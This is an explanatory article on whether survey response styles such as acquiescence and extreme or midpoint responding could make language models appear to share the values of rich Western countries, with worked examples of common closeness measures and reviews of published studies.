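# Survey response styles as a confound in comparing AI models' values with those of nations

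## How models are compared with countries, and what response styles are

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. Its answers to questions about religion, family or politics can read like opinions, and since the early 2020s researchers have tried to measure those opinions with questionnaires written for people. They put the questions to a model, turn its answers into numbers and look for the countries whose people answered most similarly.

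An answer on a rating scale depends on both what the respondent thinks and how the respondent uses scales. Suppose a model is asked many times to rate its agreement with a statement from 1 to 5, and its average of 3.4 matches that of a national sample. If people in that country tend to tick "agree" whatever the statement, and the model's replies have the same tilt, both can average 3.4 even if their opinions differ. Survey researchers call such a tilt a response style. It could account for some of the reported closeness between models and certain nations.

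### The questionnaires

Most of these studies use the World Values Survey (WVS), which has run since 1981 and puts the same questions to national samples around the world. It covers 120 countries and territories with over 90% of the world's population, according to *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023). Interviewers question people in person and record each answer as a whole number, most often from 1 to 10 (Libovický, 2026, *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*). The European Values Study asks many of the same questions, and the merged data are called the Integrated Values Surveys (IVS). Tao and colleagues took 95 countries and territories from the WVS and 17 more from the European study, then dropped five that lacked valid answers to a question they needed.

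The Inglehart-Welzel map plots each country as one point, based on ten IVS items. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) lists them: happiness, trust in people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, whether homosexuality is justifiable, whether abortion is justifiable, national pride, and indices of "post-materialist" goals and autonomy. The horizontal axis runs from survival values (economic and physical security first) to self-expression values (tolerance, gender equality, participation). The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and is based mostly on religion, obedience and family norms. The items differ a good deal in form. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) lists two response options for the trust question and ten for the question about God.

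The European Social Survey (ESS) has measured attitudes and values in Europe since 2002. Its eleventh round, from 2023 and 2024, surveyed 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. It includes 21 items from the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which is based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Each PVQ item describes a person, and respondents rate how much that person is like them. *AI Psychometrics*, which gave language models a longer version of the test, quotes the item "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her", with six possible answers from "not like me at all" to "very much like me".

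### From replies to a ranking

Researchers comparing models with countries first choose which survey items to use. Tao and colleagues used only the ten map items. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, used all 47 ESS questions on values and opinions that were not specific to one country. Libovický left out WVS questions about income, health and personal experience, which a model would probably decline to answer, and changed "your life" to "human life" in some other questions.

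Studies also differ in how they prompt the model. Tao and colleagues told the model that it was "an average human being" answering a survey question, and repeated each question with ten variants of that phrase. Wightman and colleagues sent the question, the scale and the labels of its two ends, without assigning such a role. Some studies also use a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as someone from a named country. This tests how well the model can imitate a nation, but a good imitation of Jordan, for example, is weak evidence of which country the model resembles when the prompt doesn't name one.

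Studies differ in how they turn a model's replies into numbers. Wightman and colleagues asked each question 20 times and kept the most common answer. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, asked once, recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer letter, and rescaled those probabilities to sum to one. They call the result an opinion distribution for brevity, but say they do not think models have opinions of their own. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked the model to state what share of a population would choose each option. These three measures are not interchangeable. For example, the spread of repeated answers shows how much one model's answers vary, whereas a stated distribution is the model's estimate of how much people's answers vary. Refusals also reduce the data. Wightman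 and colleagues excluded eight questions that at least one of their ten models would not answer, most of them on controversial topics or particular institutions.

The researcher then summarizes each country's answers, usually with weights that correct for uneven sampling. Next, the researcher calculates the distance between the model's answers and each country's, and ranks the countries by that distance.

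### Measures of closeness

An alignment score is any number that measures how close a model's answers are to those of a person or population. Libovický's table of 25 studies contains eight kinds of score, counting a normalised version and its original as one. In the formulas below, $m_q$ is the model's answer to item $q$, $c_q$ is the country's mean answer to that item, and $n$ is the number of items.

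The simplest measure is the mean absolute distance, the average gap per item:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q}|m_q - c_q|$$

Wightman and colleagues apply the same idea to single respondents. For a person who answers $a_q$ on an item with $R_q$ options, the score is $1 - |a_q - m_q|/R_q$. They average this over items, then over everyone in the country. Euclidean distance between country means squares the gaps first, so that one large disagreement counts for more than several small ones:

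$$E = \sqrt{\sum_{q}(m_q - c_q)^2}$$

A similar measure, the mean squared difference, averages the squared gaps without taking the square root. Libovický computed it between pairs of countries, on answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It was 0.009 for the United States and Britain and 0.069 for Germany and Iran, which gives some sense of what counts as near.

Correlation across items asks whether the model scores high where the country scores high, and ignores the overall level. With $\bar m$ and $\bar c$ as the averages over all items, it is

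$$r = \frac{\sum_q (m_q-\bar m)(c_q-\bar c)}{\sqrt{\sum_q (m_q-\bar m)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_q (c_q-\bar c)^2}}$$

All of these reduce the model, and most reduce the country, to one number per item. The Wasserstein distance compares whole distributions of answers. It is the least amount of "moving" that turns one distribution into the other, where shifting a share of respondents by one option costs that share. On a scale of $N$ ordered options it equals

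$$W_q = \sum_{k=1}^{N-1}|F_m(k)-F_c(k)|$$

where $F(k)$ is the share of answers at option $k$ or below. Santurkar and colleagues divide $W_q$ by its maximum, $N-1$, subtract the result from 1 and average over questions. They chose it because survey options have an order. If everyone in a population answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is nearer than one that answers "not at all", and measures that treat the options as unrelated boxes miss this. Jensen-Shannon similarity, which *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) averages over WVS questions, is a measure of that kind.

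The mean of 3.4 from the opening shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose 60% of the country answers 5 and 40% answers 1, while the model answers 3 60% of the time and 4 otherwise. Both means are 3.4, so comparing means suggests a perfect match. The Wasserstein distance is 1.6 out of a possible 4, for an alignment of 0.6. Wightman and colleagues' formula also gives 0.6, since the model's most common answer, 3, is two steps away from every respondent's. Jensen-Shannon similarity is at its minimum, because the country and the model have no answers in common. Measures also disagree on real data, though less sharply. Libovický compared the mean squared difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which also ignores the order of the options. The two had a correlation of 0.83 for one small open model, Mistral 2, but only 0.28 for another, LLaMA 3.

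Position on the map is the most elaborate measure. Nguyen and Ahmad, who follow Tao and colleagues here, standardise the country means on the ten items and run a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of items along which countries differ most. They stretch and shift the first two components to fit the published chart:

$$x = 1.81\,PC_1 + 0.38,\qquad y = 1.61\,PC_2 - 0.01$$

The same weights are used to place the model's answers on the map, and closeness is measured as the straight-line distance to each country's point. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, Tao and colleagues report distances from 0.20 (Finland) to 4.10 (Jordan). Daryani and colleagues split the ten items into thirteen components, standardise each one and take plain averages for the two axes instead of using principal components.

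### Response styles and their indices

Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, in *Response Styles in Survey Research*, define response styles as tendencies to answer survey questions in certain ways regardless of content. Their review describes eight, of which three matter most here. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with statements whatever they assert. Extreme responding is the tendency to choose the end points of a scale, and midpoint responding is the tendency to choose its middle.

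Response styles are usually measured by simple counts. On five-point items, the acquiescence index is the share of answers at 4 or 5. Many researchers subtract the share at 1 or 2, which gives net acquiescence. *The GAB-A*, a validation study of a questionnaire on gender stereotypes, uses a cruder measure of acquiescence, the mean of the raw answers. The extreme responding index is the share of answers at 1 or 5, and the midpoint responding index is the share at 3. Someone who answers ten items with 5, 4, 4, 3, 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 and 4 scores 0.6 on acquiescence (0.4 net), 0.3 on extreme responding and 0.2 on midpoint responding.

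These counts work only if the items have little to do with one another, as Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas note. A devout person who agrees with ten statements praising religion is expressing a view about religion, but still scores 1.0 on the acquiescence index. If the ten statements cover topics as different as religion, traffic, cooking and taxes, no single opinion can produce ten agreements, so consistent agreement is more plausibly a response style. The best method they know is to add unrelated questions to the survey solely to measure response styles, usually five per style, or 10 to 14 when styles are the object of study. They cite a comparison in which acquiescence counted on a survey's ordinary items correlated only weakly with acquiescence counted on purpose-built items, though the two counts of extreme responding agreed better.

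Item keying can also help detect and correct for acquiescence. Agreement with a forward-keyed item shows more of what the researcher wants to measure, such as "Religion guides my decisions" in a test of religiosity. Agreement with a reverse-keyed item, such as "I could do without religion", shows less of it. Before averaging, the researcher flips the reverse-keyed answers, so that on a five-point scale an answer $a$ becomes $6-a$. A respondent who adds half a point of agreement to every answer then gains half a point on the forward-keyed items and loses half a point on the reverse-keyed ones, so the bias cancels in a test with equal numbers of both. Agreeing with both a statement and its reversal is also a direct sign of acquiescence, and some researchers count these double agreements. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas warn that good reversals are hard to write and that people may just interpret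 them differently. Most questionnaires also don't have equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

Scale length affects both midpoint and extreme responding. Alarcon and Lee (2022), in *The Relationship of Insufficient Effort Responding and Response Styles*, point out that midpoint responding can occur only on scales with an odd number of options. The centre of the PVQ's six-point scale is 3.5 and that of a ten-point WVS scale is 5.5, and respondents can't choose either value. This complicates the use of a synthetic midpoint respondent, which always picks the centre and which Wightman and colleagues use as a baseline. On an even-numbered scale, a researcher must give it either a value no person could choose or an option on one side of the centre. Extreme responding also means different things on scales of different lengths. Someone who answers at random picks an end point 40%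 of the time on a five-option scale and 20% of the time on a ten-option scale, while on the two-option trust question every answer is an end point.

*Survey Response Styles Across Cultures* (2012) classes social desirability as a response style, but it differs from the others because it depends on the content of the question. It is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. A person who wants to look good will agree with "I always keep my promises" and reject "I sometimes cheat", whereas an acquiescent person will agree with both. Counting how often a respondent chooses each answer across unrelated items will therefore not reliably detect social desirability, and subtracting a general tendency towards certain answers will not remove it. This matters in practice for language models whose developers have trained them to give acceptable answers.

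For a response style to be a confound in the comparison with nations, it has to affect the closeness score, and it has to differ between countries. If all nations used the scale alike, a shared habit could not bring a model closer to one than to another. Take acquiescence in its simplest form, as a constant $s$ that a respondent adds to an underlying opinion $o$. The gap between model and country is then

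$$m - c = (o_m - o_c) + (s_m - s_c)$$

and the survey shows only the total. Say the model's replies correspond to an opinion of 3.0 with a tilt of 0.4. Country A has an opinion of 2.9 and a tilt of 0.5, and country B an opinion of 3.0 and no tilt. The model and country A both come out at 3.4 and country B at 3.0, so the ranking puts A first, although B is the country with exactly the model's opinion.

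Published comparisons mostly place models near rich Western countries, and there are three main interpretations of that result. The first is that the models express values that those countries hold. The second is that models and respondents in those countries use rating scales in a similar way, which can appear in a closeness score as agreement on values. The third is that the models' answers vary too much with wording and chance to establish either shared values or a shared style, which Nguyen and Ahmad's measurements of noise in model answers partly support.

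## The view that models share the values of rich Western countries

Researchers who hold this view usually start with the origin of a model's training text. People in rich countries with good internet access have written far more of the text online than people elsewhere, and much of it is in English. Psychologists call such populations WEIRD, for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) argued that a model takes on the psychology of the people whose writing it learns from, which they summed up as "WEIRD in, WEIRD out". On their account, a model that answers a values questionnaire much as Canadians do has absorbed what Canadians and people like them think about family, religion and authority.

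### The nearest countries

Atari and colleagues put the questions from the seventh wave of the WVS to an OpenAI model, which the review *Measuring the Machine* (2026) lists as GPT-3.5. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question to get variation across a sample about as large as a country's. They then compared the model's answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations, using the 262 variables that remained after cleaning. The model's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group of Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest.

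For their main test, they correlated the model's answers with each nation's average human answers over all the variables, which gave one similarity score per nation. They then compared these scores with published estimates of each nation's cultural distance from the United States, which existed for 49 nations. Similarity fell with cultural distance (r = -.70) and rose with the United Nations' Human Development Index (.85), the logarithm of income per head (.85) and the share of people online (.69).

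However, even the nation most similar to a model may differ from it considerably. When Atari and colleagues reduced the data to principal components, the model was an outlier on the third and fourth components. It differed from all the human populations in some respects, even though WEIRD nations were still its closest neighbours.

Tao and colleagues found a similar result on the Inglehart-Welzel map with five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024. All five leaned towards self-expression values. They varied more on the axis from traditional to secular values, with no trend over time. The table gives map distances for the four later models. Its last two columns are averages over countries, first with a prompt that names no country and then with a persona prompt that names each country in turn.

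| Model | Nearest country | Farthest country | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden (0.24) | Jordan (5.14) | 3.35 | 2.83 |
| GPT-4 | Australia (0.86) | Jordan (4.19) | 2.69 | 1.65 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands (0.21) | Jordan (4.34) | 2.71 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | Finland (0.20) | Jordan (4.10) | 2.42 | 1.57 |

The persona prompt told the model that it was an average human being born and living in the country. With GPT-4o, it reduced the distance for 71% of countries, and the distance to Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. A fixed way of using the scale could not produce that change, although a model might also use the scale differently when it plays a Jordanian. The prompt increased the distance to some European countries, from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland and from 0.45 to 2.48 for Switzerland. GPT-4o's answers were closer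 to Finland's without the prompt than with it, so the original closeness is very unlikely to have come from an accurate picture of Finland.

### Wealth, democracy and newer models

The countries closest to the models tend to be rich, Western and democratic, so it is hard to tell which of these traits matters. In *Whose Values Prevail?*, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them. They gave GPT-3.5 Instruct 47 WVS items on social values, attitudes and stereotypes, and measured the Wasserstein distance between its answers and those of 64 countries and territories. They chose an older model because newer ones such as GPT-4 tended to give extreme probabilities and refused more questions.

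When they entered all five WEIRD properties into one regression, only two predicted closeness with the others held constant. These were national income per head, with a standardised coefficient of -0.47, and being Western, with one of -0.32. A negative coefficient means a smaller distance. They also found that the model matched East Asian countries and Russia fairly well, about as well as a cluster of English-speaking, Western European and Latin American countries. But they formed the clusters from answers to persona prompts, so this finding concerns how well the model imitates East Asian respondents, not how closely it resembles them by default.

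Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, got a different result for wealth. They ranked countries by their similarity to each of five models and compared that ranking with a ranking on each WEIRD property, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from -1 to 1. For GPT-3.5, tau was 0.42 for democracy, 0.28 for being Western and only 0.17 for income. BLOOM, an open model trained on text in 46 languages, had lower figures of 0.30, 0.11 and 0.15. No model had a figure above 0.18 for income.

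The two results don't strictly contradict each other. Kendall's tau here measures the association with one property at a time, whereas Qi and colleagues' regression holds the other four constant. The items and the measures of closeness also differ. But the claim that models share the values of *rich* countries in particular depends on the choice of method.

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compared eight newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, with 66 countries on 144 WVS questions. Each model gave a percentage for every answer option, and they scored these with the same Wasserstein-based formula that Santurkar and colleagues used. DeepSeek-R1's alignment score was 0.897 with the United States and 0.895 with Chile, against 0.788 with Myanmar and 0.786 with Egypt. China was among its six lowest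 countries, at 0.817. Slovakia and Mongolia were among its six highest, which would be unexpected if the model had absorbed the values of the rich West.

Liu and colleagues' baseline helps to explain this. They averaged the answer distributions of all the countries and scored that average as if it were another model. The average was closer to Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia than DeepSeek-R1 was, so those three countries may score well because their answers are typical. DeepSeek-R1 was closer than the average to some developed countries, and about as close to the United States. Measured against this baseline, the model still tilts towards developed countries, but less than it appears to in the raw ranking. Liu and colleagues concluded that the model captures something like an average view across countries.

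Most of these studies used questions in English, which might pull the answers towards those of English-speaking countries. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, instead asked GPT-4o-mini 13 moral questions in the languages that each country's survey had used. The model's answers still matched those of English-speaking and Western European countries best. Language did make some difference in Liu and colleagues' tests, where switching from English to Chinese raised the average score with China from 0.812 to 0.837, and switching to German raised the score with Germany from 0.841 to 0.861.

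*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) found that the 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 fell in the Catholic European zone of the map when told to answer as a typical person. Naming a country moved it part of the way towards that country. Nguyen and Ahmad tested twelve models, ten of which answered enough questions to be placed on the map. All ten, including four Chinese models, fell in the self-expression half, though noise made their exact positions uncertain. The Western placement is therefore not limited to early OpenAI models.

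### What a rating habit could and could not produce

None of these findings yet shows that the resemblance reflects shared values. The main analyses in the six largest comparisons, from Atari and colleagues to Vicario and colleagues, neither measure response style nor correct for it. They also don't include a baseline respondent without opinions, such as a simulated one that always picks the midpoint.

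Some of them did standardise the items, but that is a different operation. Tao and colleagues subtracted each item's average across the survey data and divided by its spread. If an answer is an opinion $o$ plus a tilt $s$, the standardised answer is

$$z = \frac{(o - \bar o) + (s - \bar s)}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar o$ and $\bar s$ are averages over all respondents and $\sigma$ is the spread of answers to that item. Only the average tilt drops out. A country whose people agree more than most keeps its extra agreement on every item of that kind, and so does a model.

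A shared response style can raise Atari and colleagues' correlations, even though a correlation ignores the overall level of the answers. The WVS mixes formats, and acquiescence raises answers only to statements that people can agree with. Suppose a model's opinions on four items are 3.2, 2.8, 3.2 and 2.8, and a country's are 2.8, 3.2, 2.8 and 3.2. Their correlation is -1. If the first two items are agreement statements and both respondents add a full point to them, the answers become 4.2, 3.8, 3.2 and 2.8 for the model and 3.8, 4.2, 2.8 and 3.2 for the country, and the correlation rises to .72. The example exaggerates the effect, because a full point is a large shift and real opinions differ by more than these do. The correlations of .85 with income and human development don't rule out a shared style, since scale use also varies with national wealth.

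Answers to individual moral questions are better evidence. Vicario and colleagues' 13 items all ask how far an action can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). On bribery, tax cheating, fare dodging and false benefit claims, GPT-4o-mini's answers were close to 1 for nearly every country. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers were close to the averages of WEIRD countries, where people are more accepting of these things. A habit of choosing low numbers could explain only the first set of answers, and a habit of choosing middle numbers could explain only the second. Since the scale was the same for every item, the difference must come from the content of the questions.

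On bribery and the other civic offences, the model was stricter than the public in almost every country, WEIRD or not, so it doesn't answer like a typical Westerner. Social desirability, which lies somewhere between a response style and a value, would fit its answers to both groups of items.

A rating habit could more easily affect a model's position on the map. Countries in the map's secular, self-expressive corner are those whose people give low ratings to the importance of God and high ratings to the justifiability of homosexuality and abortion, all on ten-point scales. A tendency to choose middle ratings could move a model part of the way toward that corner. In much of the world, people rate God's importance near the top of the scale and the justifiability of homosexuality near the bottom, so a respondent who answered 5 to both would look more secular and more tolerant than the world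 average, and therefore more Western. A general tendency to choose high ratings could not put a model in that corner, because it would also raise the rating of God's importance.

*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* gives answers from GPT-3.5 that allow a similar check. Asked whether it is justified for a man to beat his wife, the model chose "never justified", as did 91% of New Zealanders and 23% of people in Tajikistan. It chose "quite a lot" for its confidence in the police, as did 60% of Germans and 31% of Libyans, and for its confidence in the World Health Organization, as did 50% of Canadians and 24% of Moroccans. A fixed preference for end points or for moderate options could not produce all three answers, because "never justified" is an end point and "quite a lot" is the second of four options. The two confidence answers are weaker evidence by themselves, because a respondent who always picked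 the mildly positive option would give the same answers without having an opinion of either institution.

Other answers in the same study fit poorly with the view that models share the values of WEIRD countries. GPT-3.5 was the model closest to those countries overall, yet it agreed that a man should know where his wife or girlfriend is all the time, that men should be the ones to provide for the family, and that avoiding pregnancy is a woman's responsibility. People in Kenya and Zimbabwe are more likely to agree with such statements than people in New Zealand or Australia. A tendency to agree with any statement would easily explain the model's answers. However, Zhou and colleagues chose these answers as examples of human-rights violations, so they don't show how common such agreement was.

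Liu and colleagues checked whether their models contradicted themselves, and every model was perfectly consistent on four questions about gender equality. This doesn't establish that the models hold a settled opinion, because the measure counts how many answers fall on the same side of the scale. A model that agreed with all four statements regardless of content would also get a perfect score.

### Tasks without rating scales

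If a model has absorbed a WEIRD psychology, it should also show in tasks that have no rating scale to misuse. Atari and colleagues tested this with two tasks from cultural psychology. In the triad task, people see three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and say which two are most closely related. WEIRD people tend to pair words by category (hair and beard), while people elsewhere more often pair them by relationship (hair and shampoo). Atari and colleagues queried the model 1,100 times with 20 triads and compared its choices with those of 31 populations. Its choices were closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

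Acquiescence, extreme responding and midpoint responding cannot explain that result, because the task has no statement to agree with and no scale with ends or a middle to choose. The result is the clearest evidence that the resemblance goes beyond scale use. But the task measures how respondents group things, and someone who pairs hair with beard could hold any view about abortion or obedience to parents.

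The other task asks people to complete sentences that begin "I am". WEIRD people mostly name personal characteristics, such as being athletic or hard-working, while people in other societies more often mention family ties and social roles. The model's answers followed the WEIRD pattern. But Atari and colleagues had prompted it for ten ways in which "an average person" might identify themselves, and they treated the answers as the model's representation of people in general. A model could describe the average person as an individualist even if its own values were not individualist.

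Nguyen and Ahmad cite a 2024 study from outside psychology, in which Naous and colleagues replaced Arab names and objects in texts with Western ones and found that even models built for Arabic defaulted to Western culture. VentureBeat's *large language models exhibit significant western cultural bias study finds* describes Georgia Tech research that tested models on tasks including story writing and judging a text's sentiment. GPT-4 and the Arabic model JAIS-Chat both filled in Arabic prompts with things from Western culture. A rating habit can't explain these results either. They suggest that the models have seen a lot of Western material, but mentioning Western things in a story is not the same as endorsing Western views. The claim about shared values is mainly about judgments on religion, sex or authority, and neither these tests nor Atari and colleagues' tasks require such judgments.

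### Training text and human feedback

Holders of this view can also offer a plausible cause: rich Western countries may supply a larger share of the training text. Developers seldom publish who wrote that text, so Qi and colleagues tested the idea indirectly, using three national figures as stand-ins for a country's share of it: the number of internet users, the percentage of people online, and Freedom House's rating of internet freedom. They then examined how much these figures explained the link between a country's being Western or rich and its closeness to the model.

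Internet freedom mediated part of the relationship. The indirect effects were between -0.15 and -0.22, while direct effects of -0.28 to -0.53 remained. The percentage of people online was not a significant mediator, and the number of users was unrelated to closeness. That last result counts against the simplest version of the explanation, in which a country influences a model in proportion to how much its people write. Internet freedom is also a rough proxy for what citizens post online, since free countries differ from unfree ones in many other ways.

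The other suspected cause is human feedback. After the first stage of training, developers commonly have people judge a model's replies, then train the model towards the replies they prefer. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that raters drawn mostly from WEIRD populations will reward one set of cultural assumptions over others. Some circumstantial evidence supports this. Tao and colleagues noticed a marked shift towards secular values between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5-turbo, the first of their models to learn from human feedback, but they considered the connection speculative. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the WVS wave of 2017 to 2022 better than the two earlier waves. They suggested that the cause might be present-day raters or the greater amount of recent text online.

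If training is the cause, we might expect models from different places to differ. Tan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AI models as cultural beings*, compared ChatGPT with the Chinese model ErnieBot and found distinct cultural perspectives. But DeepSeek-R1 was far from China in Liu and colleagues' ranking, and its pattern across countries resembled GPT-4's. This may be because Chinese and American developers train on much of the same text.

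Even a well-supported account of how the models were trained would not establish what they learned. People who write and rate text pass on their ways of answering as well as their opinions. For example, raters who prefer agreeable replies could teach a model to agree with statements in general, and it would then do the same on a questionnaire.

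## The view that shared scale use can pass for shared values

If people who write and rate training text pass on their habits of using response scales, a model could rank near a country because the two use the scales similarly. Few researchers argue outright that this explains why models are placed near Western countries. Wightman and colleagues raise it as a possibility to rule out, since how strongly people express opinions may vary with language and culture and, within a country, with self-confidence or interest in a topic. The case for taking it seriously is mostly arithmetical, because differences in scale use can put countries in the wrong order under most of the usual closeness scores.

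### Stretch and shift

A short formula separates an opinion from the way a respondent reports it:

$$a = M + k\,(o - M) + s$$

Here $a$ is the answer, $M$ is the scale's midpoint, and $o$ is the opinion, meaning the answer a respondent would give without any response style. The stretch $k$ represents extreme or midpoint responding. Answers land further from the midpoint than the opinions behind them when $k$ is above 1, and nearer when it is below 1. The shift $s$ represents acquiescence and is positive for someone who agrees too readily.

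The example uses six items on a scale from 1 to 5, with the shift set to zero. The language model and country A hold the same opinions, while country C holds the opposite ones.

| | Opinions, items 1–3 and 4–6 | Stretch | Answers, items 1–3 and 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4 and 2 | 0.4 | 3.4 and 2.6 |
| Country A | 4 and 2 | 1.6 | 4.6 and 1.4 |
| Country C | 2 and 4 | 0.2 | 2.8 and 3.2 |

The model's mean absolute distance is 1.2 from country A and 0.6 from country C, which makes it twice as close to the country it disagrees with on every item. Correlation across items ranks the two countries correctly, with +1 for country A and -1 for country C.

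The reversal needs a particular combination of styles. If all opinions lie a distance $d$ from the midpoint, the gap is $(k_A - k_m)d$ to country A and $(k_m + k_C)d$ to country C, so C comes out closer whenever

$$k_A > 2k_m + k_C$$

In this example, this cannot happen to a model that uses the scale neutrally ($k_m = 1$), because country A would need a stretch above 2, which would push its opinions past the ends of the scale. The models at risk are those whose answers stay near the middle. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, found this pattern on average across 37 models.

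The difference in the example is also extreme. With answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the mean squared difference between the model and country A is 0.09, more than Libovický found between Germany and Iran. Style alone probably doesn't separate real nations that far, but smaller differences could still reorder countries that are nearly tied. In Liu and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-R1's alignment scores with the United States and Chile were 0.002 apart.

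Someone who thinks the models do share Western values could reply that the distance is correct. A person who is lukewarm about religion may have more in common with a lukewarm unbeliever than with a zealot, and 3.4 is nearer to 2.8 than to 4.6. This reply works if people in country A give more extreme answers because they hold stronger convictions, but not if they choose the ends of the scale more readily on every subject, including traffic and cooking. Value questions alone can't distinguish these explanations, because the answers show only the product $k(o - M)$. Country A's 4.6 could be an opinion of 4 with a stretch of 1.6, or an opinion of 4.6 reported without stretching. Survey researchers therefore use unrelated items to measure response style.

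### Respondents without opinions

The problem is easiest to see with a respondent that has no opinions at all. A stretch and shift of zero give the synthetic midpoint respondent, which answers $M$ to everything. Its mean absolute distance to a person who answers $a_q$ on item $q$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_q |a_q - M|$$

Wightman and colleagues define a person's extremeness this way, except that they first put all scales on a common range. The midpoint respondent is therefore closest to the mildest people and farthest from the most extreme ones, whichever side they are on. In the example, it is 0.2 from country C and 1.6 from country A, and it would also be 1.6 from a country that reversed all of A's answers.

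Averaging these distances over the people in each country ranks nations by how extreme their respondents' answers are. The ranking can't reflect agreement on values, because the midpoint respondent has no values to agree with. For the same reason, Wightman and colleagues attribute any pattern in such a ranking to response style. That goes a little too far, since strong convictions also move people away from the middle.

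The result also depends on whether the researcher measures distance to individual people or to the country's mean. Suppose half of a country answers 1 on a five-point scale and the other half answers 5. A model that answers 3 is two points away from every person there but matches the country's mean exactly. Scores based on means can therefore place a model that stays near the midpoint close to divided countries as well as to moderate ones.

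Modest differences in how extreme people's answers are would be enough to affect the comparison. Wightman and colleagues averaged alignment over their ten models and found a gap of 0.09 between the best-matched country, Sweden, and the worst-matched, Bulgaria. Their formula divides each distance by the number of options. On five-option items, a model that always chose the midpoint would produce the same gap if Bulgarians' answers were on average 0.45 points further from the middle than Swedes'. This calculation shows only how large the difference in style would have to be.

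A respondent that answers at random shows a weaker form of the same tendency. On a scale from 1 to 5, its possible distances from a person who answers 3 are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, which average 1.2. From a person who answers 4 they are 3, 2, 1, 0 and 1, which average 1.4. From a person who answers 5 they run from 4 down to 0 and average 2.0. On a scale with $N$ options, the expected distance from a person whose answer lies $e$ points from the midpoint is

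$$\frac{N^2-1}{4N} + \frac{e^2}{N}$$

The first term is the same for everyone, and the second grows as answers become more extreme. Wightman and colleagues note an equivalent result for their own score, where the expected alignment of a random answerer falls steadily as a person's answers move away from the midpoint.

If a researcher puts the same question to a random respondent many times, the mean answer approaches 3, which is also the mean for a respondent who always picks the midpoint. So when a researcher compares means, noise in a model's answers tends to bring the model nearer to countries whose own means lie close to the middle. This follows from the arithmetic, but whether it has changed any published ranking is untested.

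### How style affects each measure

Some closeness measures use whole distributions of answers, so the example also assumes that each average comes from answers at the two nearest whole numbers. The model's 3.4 is then 60% threes and 40% fours, and country A's 4.6 is 40% fours and 60% fives. Every measure in the table except correlation puts the model closer to country C.

| Measure | Model and country A | Model and country C |
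|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute distance | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Euclidean distance | 2.94 | 1.47 |
| Wasserstein-based alignment | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (0 = identical, 1 = no overlap) | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Wightman and colleagues' score | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Correlation across items | +1 | -1 |

Stretch and shift both affect the mean absolute distance and the squared measures, and for the squared ones algebra shows where each style enters. Write $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_c$ for the spread of the model's and the country's answers across items, and $r$ for their correlation. Then

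$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_q (m_q-c_q)^2 = (\bar m-\bar c)^2 + (\sigma_m-\sigma_c)^2 + 2\sigma_m\sigma_c(1-r)$$

A difference in shift affects the first term, and a difference in stretch mainly affects the second. Only the third term depends on whether the model and the country give high ratings to the same items, and it is small whenever either one's ratings stay near the middle. For country C the third term is only 0.32, even though the country's ratings disagree with the model's as completely as possible. For country A the third term is zero, and the difference in stretch accounts for the total of 1.44.

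Wightman and colleagues' score separates the two countries by 0.28, compared with 0.15 for the Wasserstein-based alignment. The difference is larger because their score uses the model's most common answer to each item. In the example, that answer is 3 on all six items, since threes make up 60% of the model's replies to each one. The score therefore represents a model with mild opinions as one that always chooses the midpoint.

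Both styles also affect the Wasserstein distance. For a midpoint respondent, this distance equals the average distance of a country's answers from the midpoint, so it again ranks countries by how extreme their answers are. For a model that assigns equal probability to all five options, the distance is 1.2 to a country where everyone answers 3, 0.8 to a country split evenly between 1 and 5, and zero to a country that spreads its answers evenly. Comparing random answers with each person's answer reverses the order of the first two countries, with an average distance of 1.2 for the unanimous country and 2.0 for the split one. Which nations seem closest to a respondent without opinions therefore depends on the measure.

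Jensen-Shannon similarity and the Kullback-Leibler divergence depend only on how much of each distribution falls on each option. Two populations that both mostly choose the middle option look alike under these measures, and so do two that both mostly choose the ends. Acquiescence also affects these measures, because a shift of a single option can remove most of the overlap between two distributions.

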